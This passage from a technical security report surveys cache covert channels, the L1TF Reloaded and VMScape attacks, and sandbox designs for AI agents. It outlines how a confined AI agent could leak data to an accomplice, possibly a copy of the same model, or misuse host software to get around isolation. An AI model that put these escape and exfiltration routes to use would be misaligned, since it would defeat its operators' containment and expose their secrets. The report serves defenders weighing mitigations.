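| Cache, Ristenpart and colleagues | Amazon EC2 | 0.2 bits/s | Not given | 463 days |
| Memory bus, an earlier result that Maurice and colleagues cite | Amazon EC2 | 100 bits/s | 0.75% | 22 hours |
| Cache, Liu and colleagues | Laboratory desktop | 1.2 Mbit/s | 22% | 7 seconds, badly garbled |
| Cache, Liu and colleagues | Laboratory server | 600 kbit/s | Under 1% | 13 seconds |
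| Cache, Maurice and colleagues | Amazon EC2 | 45 KB/s (362 kbit/s) | None | 22 seconds |
| Cache, Maurice and colleagues | Amazon EC2, with a third virtual machine under heavy load | 34 KB/s (274 kbit/s) | None | 29 seconds |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different machines and counted errors differently. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026) reviews how researchers in the field have benchmarked their attacks, including these.

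Errors arise in these channels because the hypervisor and operating system regularly pause programs to let others run. If the receiver pauses while the sender continues, some bits are lost, and if the sender pauses, the receiver records bits that nobody sent. A single missing bit shifts everything after it, which ordinary error correction can't repair. For this reason, some researchers had assumed that noise would make these channels unusable. Maurice and colleagues borrowed solutions from wireless networks and added error correction. In their channel, the receiver requests each piece of the message in turn, and the sender repeats that piece until the next request arrives.

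They chose SSH, the standard protocol for encrypted remote login, as a demanding test because it drops the connection as soon as it receives a corrupted packet. The session stayed up while web servers ran on all three virtual machines, and they could list files and edit text through it. It became unreliable when they heavily loaded the machine that hosted the login server. Very heavy noise at the start could also stop the two sides from agreeing on which cache sets to use.

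A spy program must find the right cache set among thousands and be monitoring it when the victim uses its key, and it can't get the victim to resend a bit it missed. Cooperating programs can agree beforehand on the sets, the timing and how to resend missed bits. On Cloud Run, Zhao and colleagues recovered roughly 3,900 secret bits per victim in 19 seconds, or about 200 bits per second. Maurice and colleagues sent data between cooperating programs about 1,800 times as fast, on older machines. Cooperating programs can also send any data, whereas a spy gets only what the victim's pattern of memory use reveals.

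A confined AI agent can leak data through these channels only if an accomplice receives it. The accomplice must run on the same physical machine, and for the 2017 channel on the same processor. It must know how the agent will encode its message, and it needs a way to pass the data on that the agent lacks, such as an internet connection. It could be a virtual machine rented by an outsider who wants the agent's data, another customer's program that an attacker has taken over, or a second agent. An operator who runs many copies of one model on a machine, some with internet access and some without, may unintentionally supply the accomplice. Copies of the same model might arrive at the same code without having communicated before, though the experiments here all used programs that one team had written to work together.

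### Who has to apply each defence

Developers can protect encryption software from cache attacks by writing constant-time code, in which neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses they access depend on a secret. An attacker can still watch the cache but sees the same pattern for every key.

Removing these leaks from cryptographic code is difficult. The OpenSSL code that Zhao and colleagues attacked performed the same series of operations for a secret bit of 0 as for a 1, so its total running time didn't reveal the bit. But the instructions for the two cases lay in different cache lines, so the attackers could still tell which had run. After the Flush+Reload attack, GnuPG's developers used the same routine for squaring and multiplying so that an observer couldn't tell them apart. Liu and colleagues then recovered the key by observing the program's lookups in a table of stored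 values that it used for multiplication. They sent GnuPG's developers a patch that made those lookups independent of the key, but acknowledged that the patched program was still not fully constant-time.

Cloud customers usually can't rewrite a library, but they can keep it up to date, which would have defeated the attack on Cloud Run. Constant-time code is slower, though, and programmers use it mainly for encryption. It doesn't hide how busy a website is or when somebody is typing. It also doesn't stop a covert channel, because the sender deliberately makes its memory use depend on the secret.

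Dividing the cache between customers would stop both spying and covert messages through it, and would protect even badly written software. Only the cloud company can do this, and the better methods need suitable hardware. A hypervisor can give each customer memory that maps to different cache sets, but this wastes memory and rules out the large pages that many programs rely on for speed. Intel added a feature that divides each set instead, but according to Liu and colleagues, it supported only four groups of programs in 2015, too few for many clouds. Each cache set in the Cloud Run processors holds 11 lines, so dividing the sets could give at most 11 customers a private share. The division would also have to cover the directory that Zhao and colleagues watched.

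Chip designers have proposed scrambling which cache set each address uses, instead of dividing the cache. Zhao and colleagues consider such designs fast but incomplete as protection, and researchers were still arguing in 2025 over whether one of the strongest, MIRAGE, had been broken. Strict division also has unsolved problems. *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data* tries to make it work for programs that need to write to the same data, and *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* cites a 2026 attack on the cache partitions in NVIDIA's graphics processors. Dividing the processor's cache would also not protect other shared stores, such as the operating system's file cache, which *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) examines.

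The surest defence is not to share the machine, but the cloud company has to offer this option and the customer has to pay for it. Ristenpart and colleagues recommended it in 2009. They calculated that a customer with many virtual machines of one type should never have to pay for more than one extra physical machine, because only the last one might be partly empty. But a whole server is a large expense for a customer who needs only a small virtual machine. Liu and colleagues point out that the cloud business depends on sharing, and increasingly so as processors gain more cores.

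Customers may also want to check that no one else is using their machine. *HomeAlone* (Zhang, Juels and colleagues, 2011) adapts the cache attack to test this by having a customer's own virtual machines monitor the cache for signs of other customers' activity. Renting a whole machine for an AI agent keeps other customers' keys out of the agent's reach and leaves none of their programs on the machine to receive data it leaks. The operator's own programs may still share the machine with the agent, so it should not also hold the company's signing keys or run another agent that has internet access.

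## L1TF Reloaded on Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud

For seven years after Meltdown and Spectre became public, nobody reported a realistic transient execution attack on a public cloud. In 2025, researchers in Amsterdam took a web server's private key from a neighbouring virtual machine on Google Cloud. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues presented the attack, L1TF Reloaded, in *Rain* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. The attack relied on two flaws from 2018 that the cloud companies believed they had dealt with.

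### What L1TF exposed

L1TF stands for "L1 terminal fault". L1 is the first-level data cache, the smallest and fastest cache on each core. A program that uses a page-table entry marked invalid should get a fault and no data. The affected Intel processors raised the fault, but they also checked whether the L1 cache held data for the memory location written in the invalid entry. If it did, the instructions that followed could briefly use that data and leave a trace of it, as in Meltdown.

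The flaw was especially serious for virtual machines. A guest's kernel manages its own page tables, but the addresses in them do not refer to real locations in the memory chips. The processor normally translates them a second time, using tables that the hypervisor controls, and this second step confines the guest to its own memory. L1TF skipped that step, so a guest could read anything in its core's L1 cache, including data from the hypervisor or another customer, but nothing outside that cache.

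### Why the clouds chose partial repairs

Intel removed the flaw from later processor designs, but microcode could not fix it in older processors. The only complete software fix was to stop using the hardware that performs the second translation, which cloud companies considered far too slow. They left the flaw in place and tried to keep anything worth reading out of the cache while an untrusted guest was running.

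Their first measure was to clear the L1 cache just before a guest starts or resumes. Linux can do this every time, or only after the host has run code that Linux developers have not checked for exposure of sensitive data.

Clearing the cache doesn't help if another customer's guest is running on the core's second thread, because both threads keep filling the same cache. Switching off SMT would prevent this but would make the machine much slower. The usual alternative is core scheduling, which lets two guests use a core at the same time only if they trust each other.

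But the hypervisor runs on the same cores as the guests, so while it handles a request on one thread, the guest can still be running on the other. A strict form of core scheduling pauses the second thread whenever the hypervisor runs, but this is also slow. Linux's documentation described the remaining risk as "debatable", according to the *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* that informed both companies of the attack (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025).

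The table, adapted from *Rain*, lists the data L1TF can still expose under each combination. A guest can also read its own data in every case.

| Who can use a core at the same time | No cache clearing | Clearing only after unchecked host code | Clearing before every guest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two guests | Host and other guests | Host and other guests | Host and other guests |
| Only guests that trust each other (core scheduling) | Host and other guests | Host | Host |
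| The same, with the second thread paused while the hypervisor runs | Host and other guests | Host data used by checked code | Nothing |
| One thread only (SMT off) | Host and other guests | Host data used by checked code | Nothing |

Protecting other guests requires both measures. The researchers' tests indicated that Google and Amazon both used core scheduling without the pause and cleared the cache only after the host ran unchecked code. That combination stopped one guest from reading another's data directly but left host data exposed.

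In August 2018, AWS's *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* stated that all the machines behind EC2 had the new protections, and Google listed the infrastructure that stores customer data as protected. These assurances were reasonable for the attacks known at the time, which had no good way to get another customer's data into the cache.

### How two minor weaknesses became a serious one

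Host data can include sensitive customer information, because the kernel on an ordinary Linux host maps every guest's memory. But the hypervisor normally has little reason to touch one customer's data while handling another's request, so a guest that watched the cache would learn only routine details.

The second weakness was an incomplete form of Spectre variant 1, which the researchers call half-Spectre. The processor still makes the forbidden read after a wrong guess, but the code never uses the value in a way that reveals it, so developers considered such code harmless and left much of it in place.

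The forbidden read still brings the data into the L1 cache, where L1TF can expose it. By combining the two weaknesses, a guest could read another guest's memory through the hypervisor even though the two guests never shared a core.

Security researchers had already described the combination for the Xen hypervisor in 2019, and one of them demonstrated it on Linux with vulnerable code he had added himself. In 2020, Google tried to remove all such code from KVM, the Linux hypervisor on which both companies' systems are based, but missed the instance that the Amsterdam team used. *Rain* was the first to show a complete attack on an unmodified hypervisor.

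### The test on rented machines

With permission from Amazon and Google, the researchers rented virtual machines through ordinary customer accounts and told the companies in advance which machines they would attack and when. Each attack ran on a sole-tenant host, a physical machine with only one customer, so no other customer's data was at risk. The companies confirmed that these hosts use the same hardware and software as shared ones and differ only in whose virtual machines they accept.

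Neither company gave the researchers inside information about its hypervisor or its protections, so they had to work out the relevant details by comparing what they could read with a public version of Linux. They had full control of the operating system in their own guest, as any customer who rents a virtual machine does.

The researchers targeted two other guests running Nginx, a common web server, with its standard settings. Each held a 2,048-bit private key that a thief could use to impersonate the website. The researchers also tried the attack on their own server, which ran standard Linux.

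| Host | Leak rate | Bytes read correctly | What the attack obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own server, standard Linux | About 1 byte/s | About 95% | Host data and the web servers' keys |
| Google Cloud, N1 machine type | About 1 byte/s | About 50% | Host data and the web servers' keys |
| Amazon EC2, C5 machine type | About 1 byte/s | About 95% | Host data only, including the fact that two other guests were running |

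Readings were much less reliable on Google Cloud because of an extra defence that the company has not described publicly. The researchers still obtained every bit of the keys by checking and repeating their readings. A benchmark error rate that looks high enough to stop an attack may therefore only delay a patient attacker.

On six Google hosts that were otherwise mostly idle, 25 of 28 attempts succeeded, in 14.2 hours on average. The time varied widely because the first stage, a search for a starting point in the host's memory, took between half an hour and three days, with an average of 10.9 hours. The three failed attempts all failed at this stage. Finding the victim's virtual machine took another 2.6 hours, and reading the key took only 0.4 hours.

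The researchers put the Google host's memory at about 825 GB, which would take roughly 26,000 years to copy in full at 1 byte per second. As with Branch Target Reuse, the attack was practical because the researchers could use the kernel's own records to find the data they wanted.

They then added three more guests that kept the caches, disks and network as busy as possible, while an outside computer requested pages from the victim's web server 100 times a second. All ten attempts succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average. This is good evidence that noise in a busy cloud doesn't prevent such attacks, although the noise was artificial. Amazon and Google also reproduced the results.

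A real attacker would have to get onto the same machine as a worthwhile victim, a difficulty that the test left out. The attack can identify the other guests on a host and the programs they run, so an attacker who will take any valuable key needs less luck than one with a particular target. The victim must also stay on the machine for hours or days. Many rented virtual machines do, but containers on the service that Zhao and colleagues attacked often stayed for only a few minutes.

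### Months without an alarm

The researchers developed and ran the attack on the two clouds over several months. Amazon and Google told them that no monitoring system had detected the attack, although Google had been monitoring for certain kinds of L1TF attack since 2018. The researchers know of no reliable way for a hypervisor to detect it.

This makes the lack of known thefts weaker evidence that none has happened. The 2018 argument that an attack might leave no record was mostly theoretical, but in this case two of the largest cloud companies failed to notice real attacks on their own machines. It remains possible that no criminal has tried. VUSec, the group behind the work, acknowledges that such attacks leak data only slowly and unreliably.

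An attacker may also have more direct options than a side channel. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe a software bug in KVM, reported in July 2026, that could have let a guest escape to the host and take actions there as well as read data. Google found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug in production.

The researchers thought L1TF Reloaded posed little threat to ordinary computer users. In the summary of their talk, quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data in public clouds*, they wrote that public clouds were different because "their business model is to provide remote code execution as a service". A company that gives an AI agent its own virtual machine does much the same thing. An agent that controls the guest's operating system has the access the researchers started with, though not necessarily their skill.

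### Why Amazon's hypervisor exposed less

Amazon's machines had the same processors and vulnerable hypervisor code, and the attack read host memory there as accurately as on standard Linux. It failed to reach the web servers' keys because Amazon does not keep guests' memory mapped in the hypervisor's page tables.

Kalyazin (2026), an Amazon engineer, proposes the same protection for Linux in *Direct Map Removal Support for guest_memfd*. Kalyazin explains that the processor needs a page-table entry to find data, even when it reads speculatively. If the hypervisor has no entry for a guest's memory, the processor blocks the read before it can leave any trace. The protection doesn't depend on finding every piece of vulnerable code or on recognising an attack. Separate kernel page tables stopped Meltdown in a similar way.

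Amazon presented the result as a success for its design. Saidi wrote in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that the guest data of customers on Nitro, Amazon's current virtualisation system, "is not at risk". One of his co-authors, Moritz Lipp, had led the Meltdown paper and now works at Amazon. Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that Amazon credited Nitro's architecture rather than patches or "reactive mitigation".

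Amazon had isolated guest memory before anyone tried the L1TF Reloaded attack, and AWS had already described the design as giving "natural immunity" to L1TF. The test supports that claim for guests' data, at least on the machine type the researchers tried. But "immunity" is too strong for the system as a whole, because the researchers could read the host's own memory.

The researchers described the risk at Amazon as weaker system security, with no direct danger to customers' data. Host memory that contains no customer secrets can still help an attacker who also has a way to break into the hypervisor, but reading it is much less useful than being able to read any guest's memory.

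The test also did not establish exactly what Amazon leaves out of the page tables. Hertogh and colleagues at first could not read the hypervisor's record about a neighbouring guest, but later found it mapped elsewhere in the host's memory. That record did not contain the guest's own data. The researchers did not check every other place where guest data might briefly appear, such as disk and network buffers, and they urged Amazon to publish the details.

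AWS answers part of that concern in its documentation, which says that separate hardware handles customers' disk and network data, so that data does not pass through the host's memory or the main processor's caches. AWS has since moved all access to guests' memory and processor registers into one small component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. It says it has formally verified this component, meaning it has proved mathematically that the component behaves as specified. Such a proof covers only what its specification includes. The proofs for the seL4 kernel, for example, leave out timing.

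### The Linux patch and Google's response

The researchers notified Google and Amazon in May 2025 and later told Intel, Linux's developers and other cloud companies. They made the attack public that August at WHY2025, a hacker conference in the Netherlands.

The researchers wrote a small Linux patch that keeps the requested position inside the list even when the processor guesses wrongly, so the code they had exploited can no longer fetch arbitrary data. Linux's maintainers adopted the patch, and Google and Amazon installed it.

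The patch leaves L1TF and the rest of the half-Spectre code in place. Hertogh and colleagues point out that the half-Spectre pattern is a bounds check followed by a read from a list, which programmers write all the time. Automated tools may miss some dangerous cases, and new code can add more. Google's unsuccessful clean-up in 2020 suggests that careful engineers can't rely on searching for them either.

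For this reason, Google also deployed address space isolation on its affected processors. The hypervisor normally runs with a restricted set of page tables that leaves out sensitive data. When it needs that data, it switches to a full set, and it has to apply the slow protections only then. Jackman (2024), an engineer at Google, argued in *Address Space Isolation (ASI)* that one general defence was better than custom repairs written under pressure after each new attack.

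Address space isolation and Amazon's method both rely on the processor being unable to fetch data that its current page tables don't map. Amazon leaves guests' memory out of those tables, while Google's hypervisor can map sensitive data again when it has to. Both methods require engineers to decide which data is sensitive, and a mistake could leave a secret exposed. The hypervisor's own working data also has to stay mapped.

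In a bulletin on 11 August 2025, Google Cloud said it had fixed the known risks immediately in 2018 and had been studying the "residual risk" since then. It rated the problem high severity and said customers needed to do nothing because the new fixes were already in place. According to *Rain*, Google agreed that the attack had posed a direct threat to its customers.

Google also paid the researchers $151,515, which SecurityWeek reports was its first award at the highest level of its cloud bounty programme. Google, quoted in Security Affairs' *$150K awarded for L1TF Reloaded exploit that bypasses cloud mitigations*, said that VUSec had invited it to Amsterdam to discuss research ideas and later proposed this project, which Google sponsored by providing a sole-tenant machine. Amazon also funded part of the work.

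The researchers said they were not concluding that either company's security was lacking. Readers may want to take the funding into account when judging that verdict, but the team still published a finding that was embarrassing for Google. They also have a point about openness, since companies that forbid such tests may have similar weaknesses that nobody has reported.

### Which machines remain exposed

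L1TF affects Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation. Google's bulletin lists Skylake, Broadwell and Haswell among the affected processors. Google's N1 machines may use any of these three or the older Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge chips, and all five generations are vulnerable. Amazon's C5 machines use either Skylake, which is vulnerable, or Cascade Lake, which is not.

Cloud companies keep servers for many years and don't publish how many of each kind they have. As a rough guide, the researchers counted the types of machine that customers could rent. Affected processors might be used in 4 of Amazon's 10 general-purpose types with Intel chips and 4 of Google's 20 Intel-based types. These counts don't show what share of servers is affected, but they suggest that the old chips are still common.

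Moving to newer processors removes L1TF, but not every flaw like it. Researchers have since found other ways to leak data from within a core, including one on Intel chips in 2023 and one on AMD chips in 2025. Kalyazin estimates that unmapping guests' memory stops about 60% of known speculative-execution problems, so the rest would need other fixes. *Rain* discusses a stricter design where the hypervisor and its guests never use the same core. This would stop all leaks of this type within a core, but nobody has reported how fast it is with more than one virtual machine.

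Companies that run their own KVM hosts get the patch through ordinary updates, but the more general protections have been slow to reach standard Linux. According to Jackman (2025), the kernel's maintainers did not want address space isolation if it protected only against virtual machines. They wanted it to cover ordinary programs too, so that it could replace some of the existing custom fixes. Jackman built a version that covered both, but it "performed very badly" until he designed a faster way to handle files in memory. That method was still a prototype in December 2025.

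In his slides for that month's Linux Plumbers Conference, he complains that nobody wants to review a hundred patches at once. He also argues that this approach makes it easier to predict where protection is missing, and gives the example of VMScape, a guest-to-host leak that works on newer chips.

Work on unmapping guests' memory continued in 2026. *Rain* describes the performance overhead of such protections as low, but *Leading items*, an edition of the Linux news site LWN, reports that removing memory from the kernel's page tables hurts performance and that Jackman was trying to avoid the slowdown. In July, he posted new patches that included Kalyazin's code, so by then engineers from both companies were contributing to the same fix. Until a host has such a protection, its operator depends on developers finding vulnerable code before attackers do.

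## VMScape, from a virtual machine to its host's software

VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, lets code inside a virtual machine read the memory of QEMU, a program on the host that simulates the virtual machine's hardware. L1TF Reloaded, published a month earlier, depended on a flaw that Intel has removed from its newer processors, but VMScape works even on AMD's Zen 5 chips, the company's newest at the time.

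### Four kinds of code on one core

A guest has its own kernel, so a core running a guest switches among four kinds of code: guest user programs, the guest kernel, host user programs and the host kernel.

On many Linux hosts, the hypervisor is split between the host's kernel and a user program. KVM, the kernel part, starts and stops the guest. QEMU, the user program, simulates disks, network cards and other devices. When the guest tries something the processor doesn't allow it to do directly, the processor leaves the guest and returns to KVM, which is called a VM exit. KVM handles some of these requests itself and passes the rest to QEMU.

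Processor makers had already extended predictor isolation to virtual machines. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, this dealt with the most obvious danger, but the isolation is incomplete. The researchers tested how far each kind of code could influence predictions for the others. They found that the branch predictor on every generation of AMD's Zen processors "cannot distinguish between host and guest execution". A guest program's jumps can therefore affect the processor's predictions when QEMU runs next.

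| Code that trains the predictor | Code it might mislead | Protection before VMScape |
|---|---|---|
| Guest | Host kernel, including KVM | Existing Spectre repairs |
| Guest | QEMU, as a host user program | None by default on most affected machines |
| Host | Guest | Incomplete, but the attacker must already control code on the host |
| One guest | Another guest that uses the core later | KVM clears the predictor between them |

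The gap in the second row comes from how Linux decides when to clear the predictor. The Linux kernel documentation page *VMSCAPE* explains that the earlier protections for user programs take effect when the core switches processes. A guest runs inside a thread of its own QEMU process, so a VM exit that ends in QEMU doesn't switch processes. Linux treated the guest and QEMU as one program, although a stranger may have written the guest's code.

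### What the attack read

The attacker controls a virtual machine and runs no other code on the host. The attack requires a host that uses KVM with QEMU, has an affected processor and lacks the 2025 fix. The researchers did not modify QEMU and left the host's protections at their default settings. Their complete attack ran on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips. They also list Zen 1 to 3 and Intel's Coffee Lake, an older design, as affected.

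On Zen 4, the attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second. According to the paper, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, the researchers found and read a disk-encryption key in 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes). SC Media, which relied on another news site's report, gives a total of under 13 minutes, including 128 seconds to read the key. At 32 bytes per second, the attack could read 4,096 bytes in 128 seconds. By either total, finding the key took most of the time, partly because Linux loads QEMU at a random place in memory.

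SC Media also reports that the attack read 98.7% of the data correctly but succeeded in only 43% of attempts. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, an attacker would need about 42 minutes on average instead of 18. That is still far less than the 14 hours L1TF Reloaded took on Google Cloud.

The researchers called VMScape the first complete Spectre attack in which a guest leaks arbitrary data from an unmodified hypervisor in its default configuration. The claim depends on those qualifications, because Horn's faster attack from a guest in 2018 needed a particular host kernel, and L1TF Reloaded needed L1TF as well as a form of Spectre. Kaspersky, the security company, says earlier research on virtual machines assumed the attacker had already installed malware on the host, which is true of some papers but not of Horn's.

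**Whose secrets were at risk.** Unlike L1TF Reloaded, the VMScape demonstration leaked data across the boundary between guest and host but took nothing from another customer. Each virtual machine normally has its own QEMU process, and the attack reads the one that serves the attacker. A disk key found there would normally unlock the attacker's own virtual disk, which the guest can already read in decrypted form. The harm from such a leak depends on what else the operator keeps in the process. A password for storage shared by several customers would be much more valuable than the key to one disk.

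The Linux kernel's developers describe a second danger that doesn't require QEMU to hold any secrets of its own. QEMU can normally read all of its guest's memory, so an ordinary program in the guest might be able to use QEMU to read the guest kernel's data, which the program isn't allowed to read directly. Security engineers call a program that an attacker misuses this way a "confused deputy".

This second danger could matter to an operator who gives an AI agent an ordinary user account in a virtual machine and keeps passwords elsewhere in the same machine. Even if the guest's kernel were fully patched, the agent might get around the separation inside the guest through the host's QEMU process. The documentation describes such an attack only as a possibility, and the disk-key demonstration did not test it.

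### Which Intel processors need the repair

The paper lists only one Intel design, Coffee Lake, for the main attack, but Linux applies the fix to many more. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) divides them into three groups.

The oldest group, the Skylake generation, includes Coffee Lake and lacks eIBRS, Intel's hardware isolation for the predictor. Some Cascade Lake chips have eIBRS, but Indirect Target Selection, a flaw also found in the Training Solo research, weakens its separation of guest from host. On Alder Lake and newer chips, the remaining weakness is the shared branch history that Branch History Injection exploited, which gives an attacker less direct influence over the processor's guesses. The researchers demonstrated their complete attack on AMD chips, so the fix for these newer Intel processors is a precaution against a possible attack.

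Ice Lake, an earlier design than Alder Lake, also has the branch-history weakness but does not need the repair. On Ice Lake, KVM already cleared the branch history in software after every VM exit, which protected both QEMU and the kernel. The newer chips use a hardware control that limits the effect of branch history only while the kernel is running. Engineers had introduced that control as the better protection for the kernel, but it left QEMU exposed.

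### Clearing the predictor before QEMU runs

After a guest has used a core, Linux now runs IBPB, the barrier that clears stored jump predictions, before the core returns to a user program. If KVM handles the guest's request itself and returns straight to the guest, Linux skips the barrier because no user program has run in between. Some hosts already ran the barrier on every VM exit because of two earlier flaws, Retbleed and SRSO, so those hosts don't need a second one.

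The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025. The Linux kernel's *ChangeLog 6.12.47* includes the main change, dated 14 August, and the developers had the full set of changes ready by 4 September. They explain in their summary that they chose IBPB because it works on every vulnerable processor, and left faster fixes for particular models until later.

Operators who manage their own hosts had to notice the update themselves. In November 2025, a subscriber to oss-security, a mailing list where Linux distributors and researchers announce flaws, asked why nobody had mentioned VMScape there. Solar Designer (2025), in *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape*, replied that chip makers warn software developers through their own channels and that the list mostly learns of processor flaws from Xen's advisories. Xen was not affected, so its developers had sent no advisory.

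The VMScape fix typically slows a system by about 1%, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*, a blog post about the research. The slowdown is small because a guest that mostly calculates rarely needs QEMU. In the vulnerability's official description, reproduced by the security company Mondoo, the developers warn that the slowdown is larger for programs that often switch between the hypervisor and user-level software. They add that the new barrier is not yet coordinated with Linux's existing uses of IBPB, so a core may clear its predictor more often than necessary.

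Network traffic is a good test of the worst case because QEMU may have to handle each batch of data. In *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant*, Intel engineer Gupta (2025) measured transfers between a guest and its host on Emerald Rapids, a recent Intel server processor. Gupta compared IBPB with a repair that clears only the branch history, which is enough on Alder Lake and newer chips. The table gives some of the results for UDP, a simple network protocol, relative to a host with neither repair.

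| Transfer | With IBPB | Clearing only the branch history |
|---|---|---|
| One connection, with QEMU's own network software | 12.5% slower | 1.3% faster |
| One connection, through a network bridge on the host | 9.4% slower | 0.4% slower |
| One connection, with the host's kernel moving the data | 4.3% slower | 1.0% faster |
| Four connections, through a bridge | No change | 0.9% faster |
| Sixteen connections, through a bridge | 2.2% slower | 3.8% slower |

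One test with IBPB ran 3.5% faster than the unprotected host. Neither repair should make a transfer faster, so differences of a percent or so are probably measurement noise. The slowdowns of around 10%, which occurred with a single connection and a single virtual processor, are too large to dismiss as noise. They shrank when the host's kernel moved the data, as expected if the delay comes from returning to QEMU. An operator can therefore avoid much of the slowdown and keep the protection by choosing a different kind of virtual network card.

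The repair doesn't fully protect cores that run two threads at once (SMT). Clearing the predictor when QEMU starts doesn't stop a guest on the core's other thread from training it again. The Linux kernel documentation recommends also using STIBP, which stops the two threads from influencing each other's predictions. Intel's eIBRS includes this protection. On other hosts, the administrator may have to turn on STIBP or switch off SMT, and Linux prints a warning if neither has been done.

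Linux also doesn't apply the repair when it is running as a guest. Its developers assume that a hypervisor inside a virtual machine already uses IBPB to protect itself from its guests. A company that rents one virtual machine and runs smaller ones inside it, perhaps one for each AI agent, relies on that assumption.

The Linux kernel documentation for version 7.2, a 2026 release, still describes the same conditional barrier.

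### Which clouds and vendors it concerns

KVM with QEMU is the standard open-source combination, and many smaller cloud companies and private data centres use it. Google and Amazon also use KVM, but Google wrote its own replacement for QEMU, and Amazon runs most device work on separate Nitro hardware. The published attack would not work unchanged on their systems, because it depends on particular code inside QEMU. The predictor weakness could still affect any user-level program that does QEMU's job, and the Linux fix covers such programs in general.

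Olivier Lambert, whose company develops Xen-based software, explains in a comment quoted by Solar Designer that Xen guests instead leave device requests in a queue for a separate, privileged virtual machine. The software that answers them is therefore much less likely to run on the same core straight after the guest. That virtual machine also lacks unrestricted access to the host's memory. Lambert first says this makes the attack harder, then says the same path "simply doesn't exist" on Xen. The first claim is safer because it doesn't rule out a different attack.

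The researchers didn't test Microsoft's Hyper-V or VMware's products. They told SecurityWeek that they trusted AMD and Intel to have informed Microsoft and VMware, and trusted those two companies to have added suitable protections. A computer that runs no untrusted code in virtual machines isn't exposed to VMScape.

Intel and AMD both left the repair to software. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing protections can address the problem and advises customers to install Linux updates. In a bulletin reprinted in MiTAC Computing's *Security Center*, AMD describes Zen 1 to 5 as "potentially impacted" and promises to help Linux and hypervisor developers with repairs. That wording is cautious, since the researchers had already read a key on these chips, but it may be fair for the many AMD machines that run no untrusted guests.

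**Encrypted virtual machines.** Some processors can encrypt a guest's memory so that the host can't read it, a feature AMD calls SEV and Intel calls TDX. According to Kaspersky, the VMScape researchers confirmed that SEV adds protection. It should help most against the confused-deputy problem, because QEMU can no longer read the guest's private memory decrypted. But SEV does not encrypt QEMU's own memory, so the Linux repair is still needed to protect a disk key that the operator stores there.

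Encryption also makes attacks by the host on a guest more important. Customers use encrypted virtual machines when they don't want to trust the host, so a host that can influence a guest's branch predictions becomes a possible attacker. StackWarp, a separate flaw disclosed in January 2026, shows that a malicious host can defeat SEV by other means. TechRadar's *AMD CPU users beware* reports that researchers used it to reconstruct a 2,048-bit RSA private key and get past a password check in OpenSSH on affected Zen 1 to 5 processors. StackWarp requires privileged control of the host, which an agent confined to a guest would have only after it had escaped.

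## Containers, small virtual machines and dedicated computers as sandboxes for AI agents

A company that offers an AI agent can run the agent's code in anything from an ordinary container to a separate computer. Most of these sandboxes exist mainly to stop escapes. How well they prevent leaks depends on what they share with their host and neighbours, and on what the operator keeps on the same machine.

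### Where the agent's code runs

Plain containers are the simplest option. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers run code in Docker, in a local Unix environment or in a sandbox rented from another company, according to *Best Code Execution Sandbox for OpenAI Agents SDK in 2026* by Modal, which rents out such sandboxes.

OpenAI also runs sandboxes itself, giving each session a separate Linux workspace with internet access unless the developer restricts it. OpenAI doesn't state in its guide to these sandboxes what separates one customer's workspace from another's. The word "container" doesn't rule out a virtual machine, because OpenAI describes the container for its Python tool as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine".

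Anthropic uses gVisor to sandbox the code that its model Claude runs on claude.ai, according to the company's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products*. gVisor's substitute kernel, the Sentry, handles the container's system calls and makes only a small set of calls to the host's kernel. Tencent engineers Tan, Liu and Chen report running millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents.

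A microVM is a virtual machine with few simulated devices, so it starts quickly and needs little memory. Firecracker, AWS's software for running microVMs, gives each machine one virtual processor and 128 MiB of memory by default. Kata Containers, an open-source project, puts each container in its own microVM and can run it with Firecracker, QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor. AWS also has a service for agents, AgentCore, which gives each session a microVM for up to eight hours and then erases its memory. The service's documentation page, *microVMs*, doesn't name the hypervisor.

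Google Cloud offers both gVisor and Kata. Its gVisor sandboxes start in under 200 milliseconds. Its Kata microVMs take one to two seconds, and each uses an extra quarter of a virtual processor and 130 MiB of memory. The microVMs also run inside a virtual machine that the customer has already rented, and Linux does not apply its VMScape mitigation in this nested setup.

Some agents run code on the user's own computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands as ordinary processes that the operating system restricts. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine. Companies can also run an agent's code on their own servers while Anthropic runs the program that directs the agent, as Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes. The company could reserve a physical machine for that code.

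| Arrangement | What it shares with the host | What it shares with other tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Plain container | Kernel, processor, memory chips and the kernel's cache of files | The same |
| gVisor | Processor, memory chips and usually the file cache; the kernel only through the Sentry | The same, though the operator can keep tenants off each other's cores |
| MicroVM | Hypervisor, processor and memory chips; the file cache in some storage set-ups | The same, though the operator can keep tenants off each other's cores |
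| Virtual machine on the user's computer | Hypervisor, processor, memory chips and the folders the user selects | No other tenants, but the user's own programs are there |
| Dedicated server | Whatever software the operator runs on it | Nothing inside the machine |

### Where the model's weights and the passwords are

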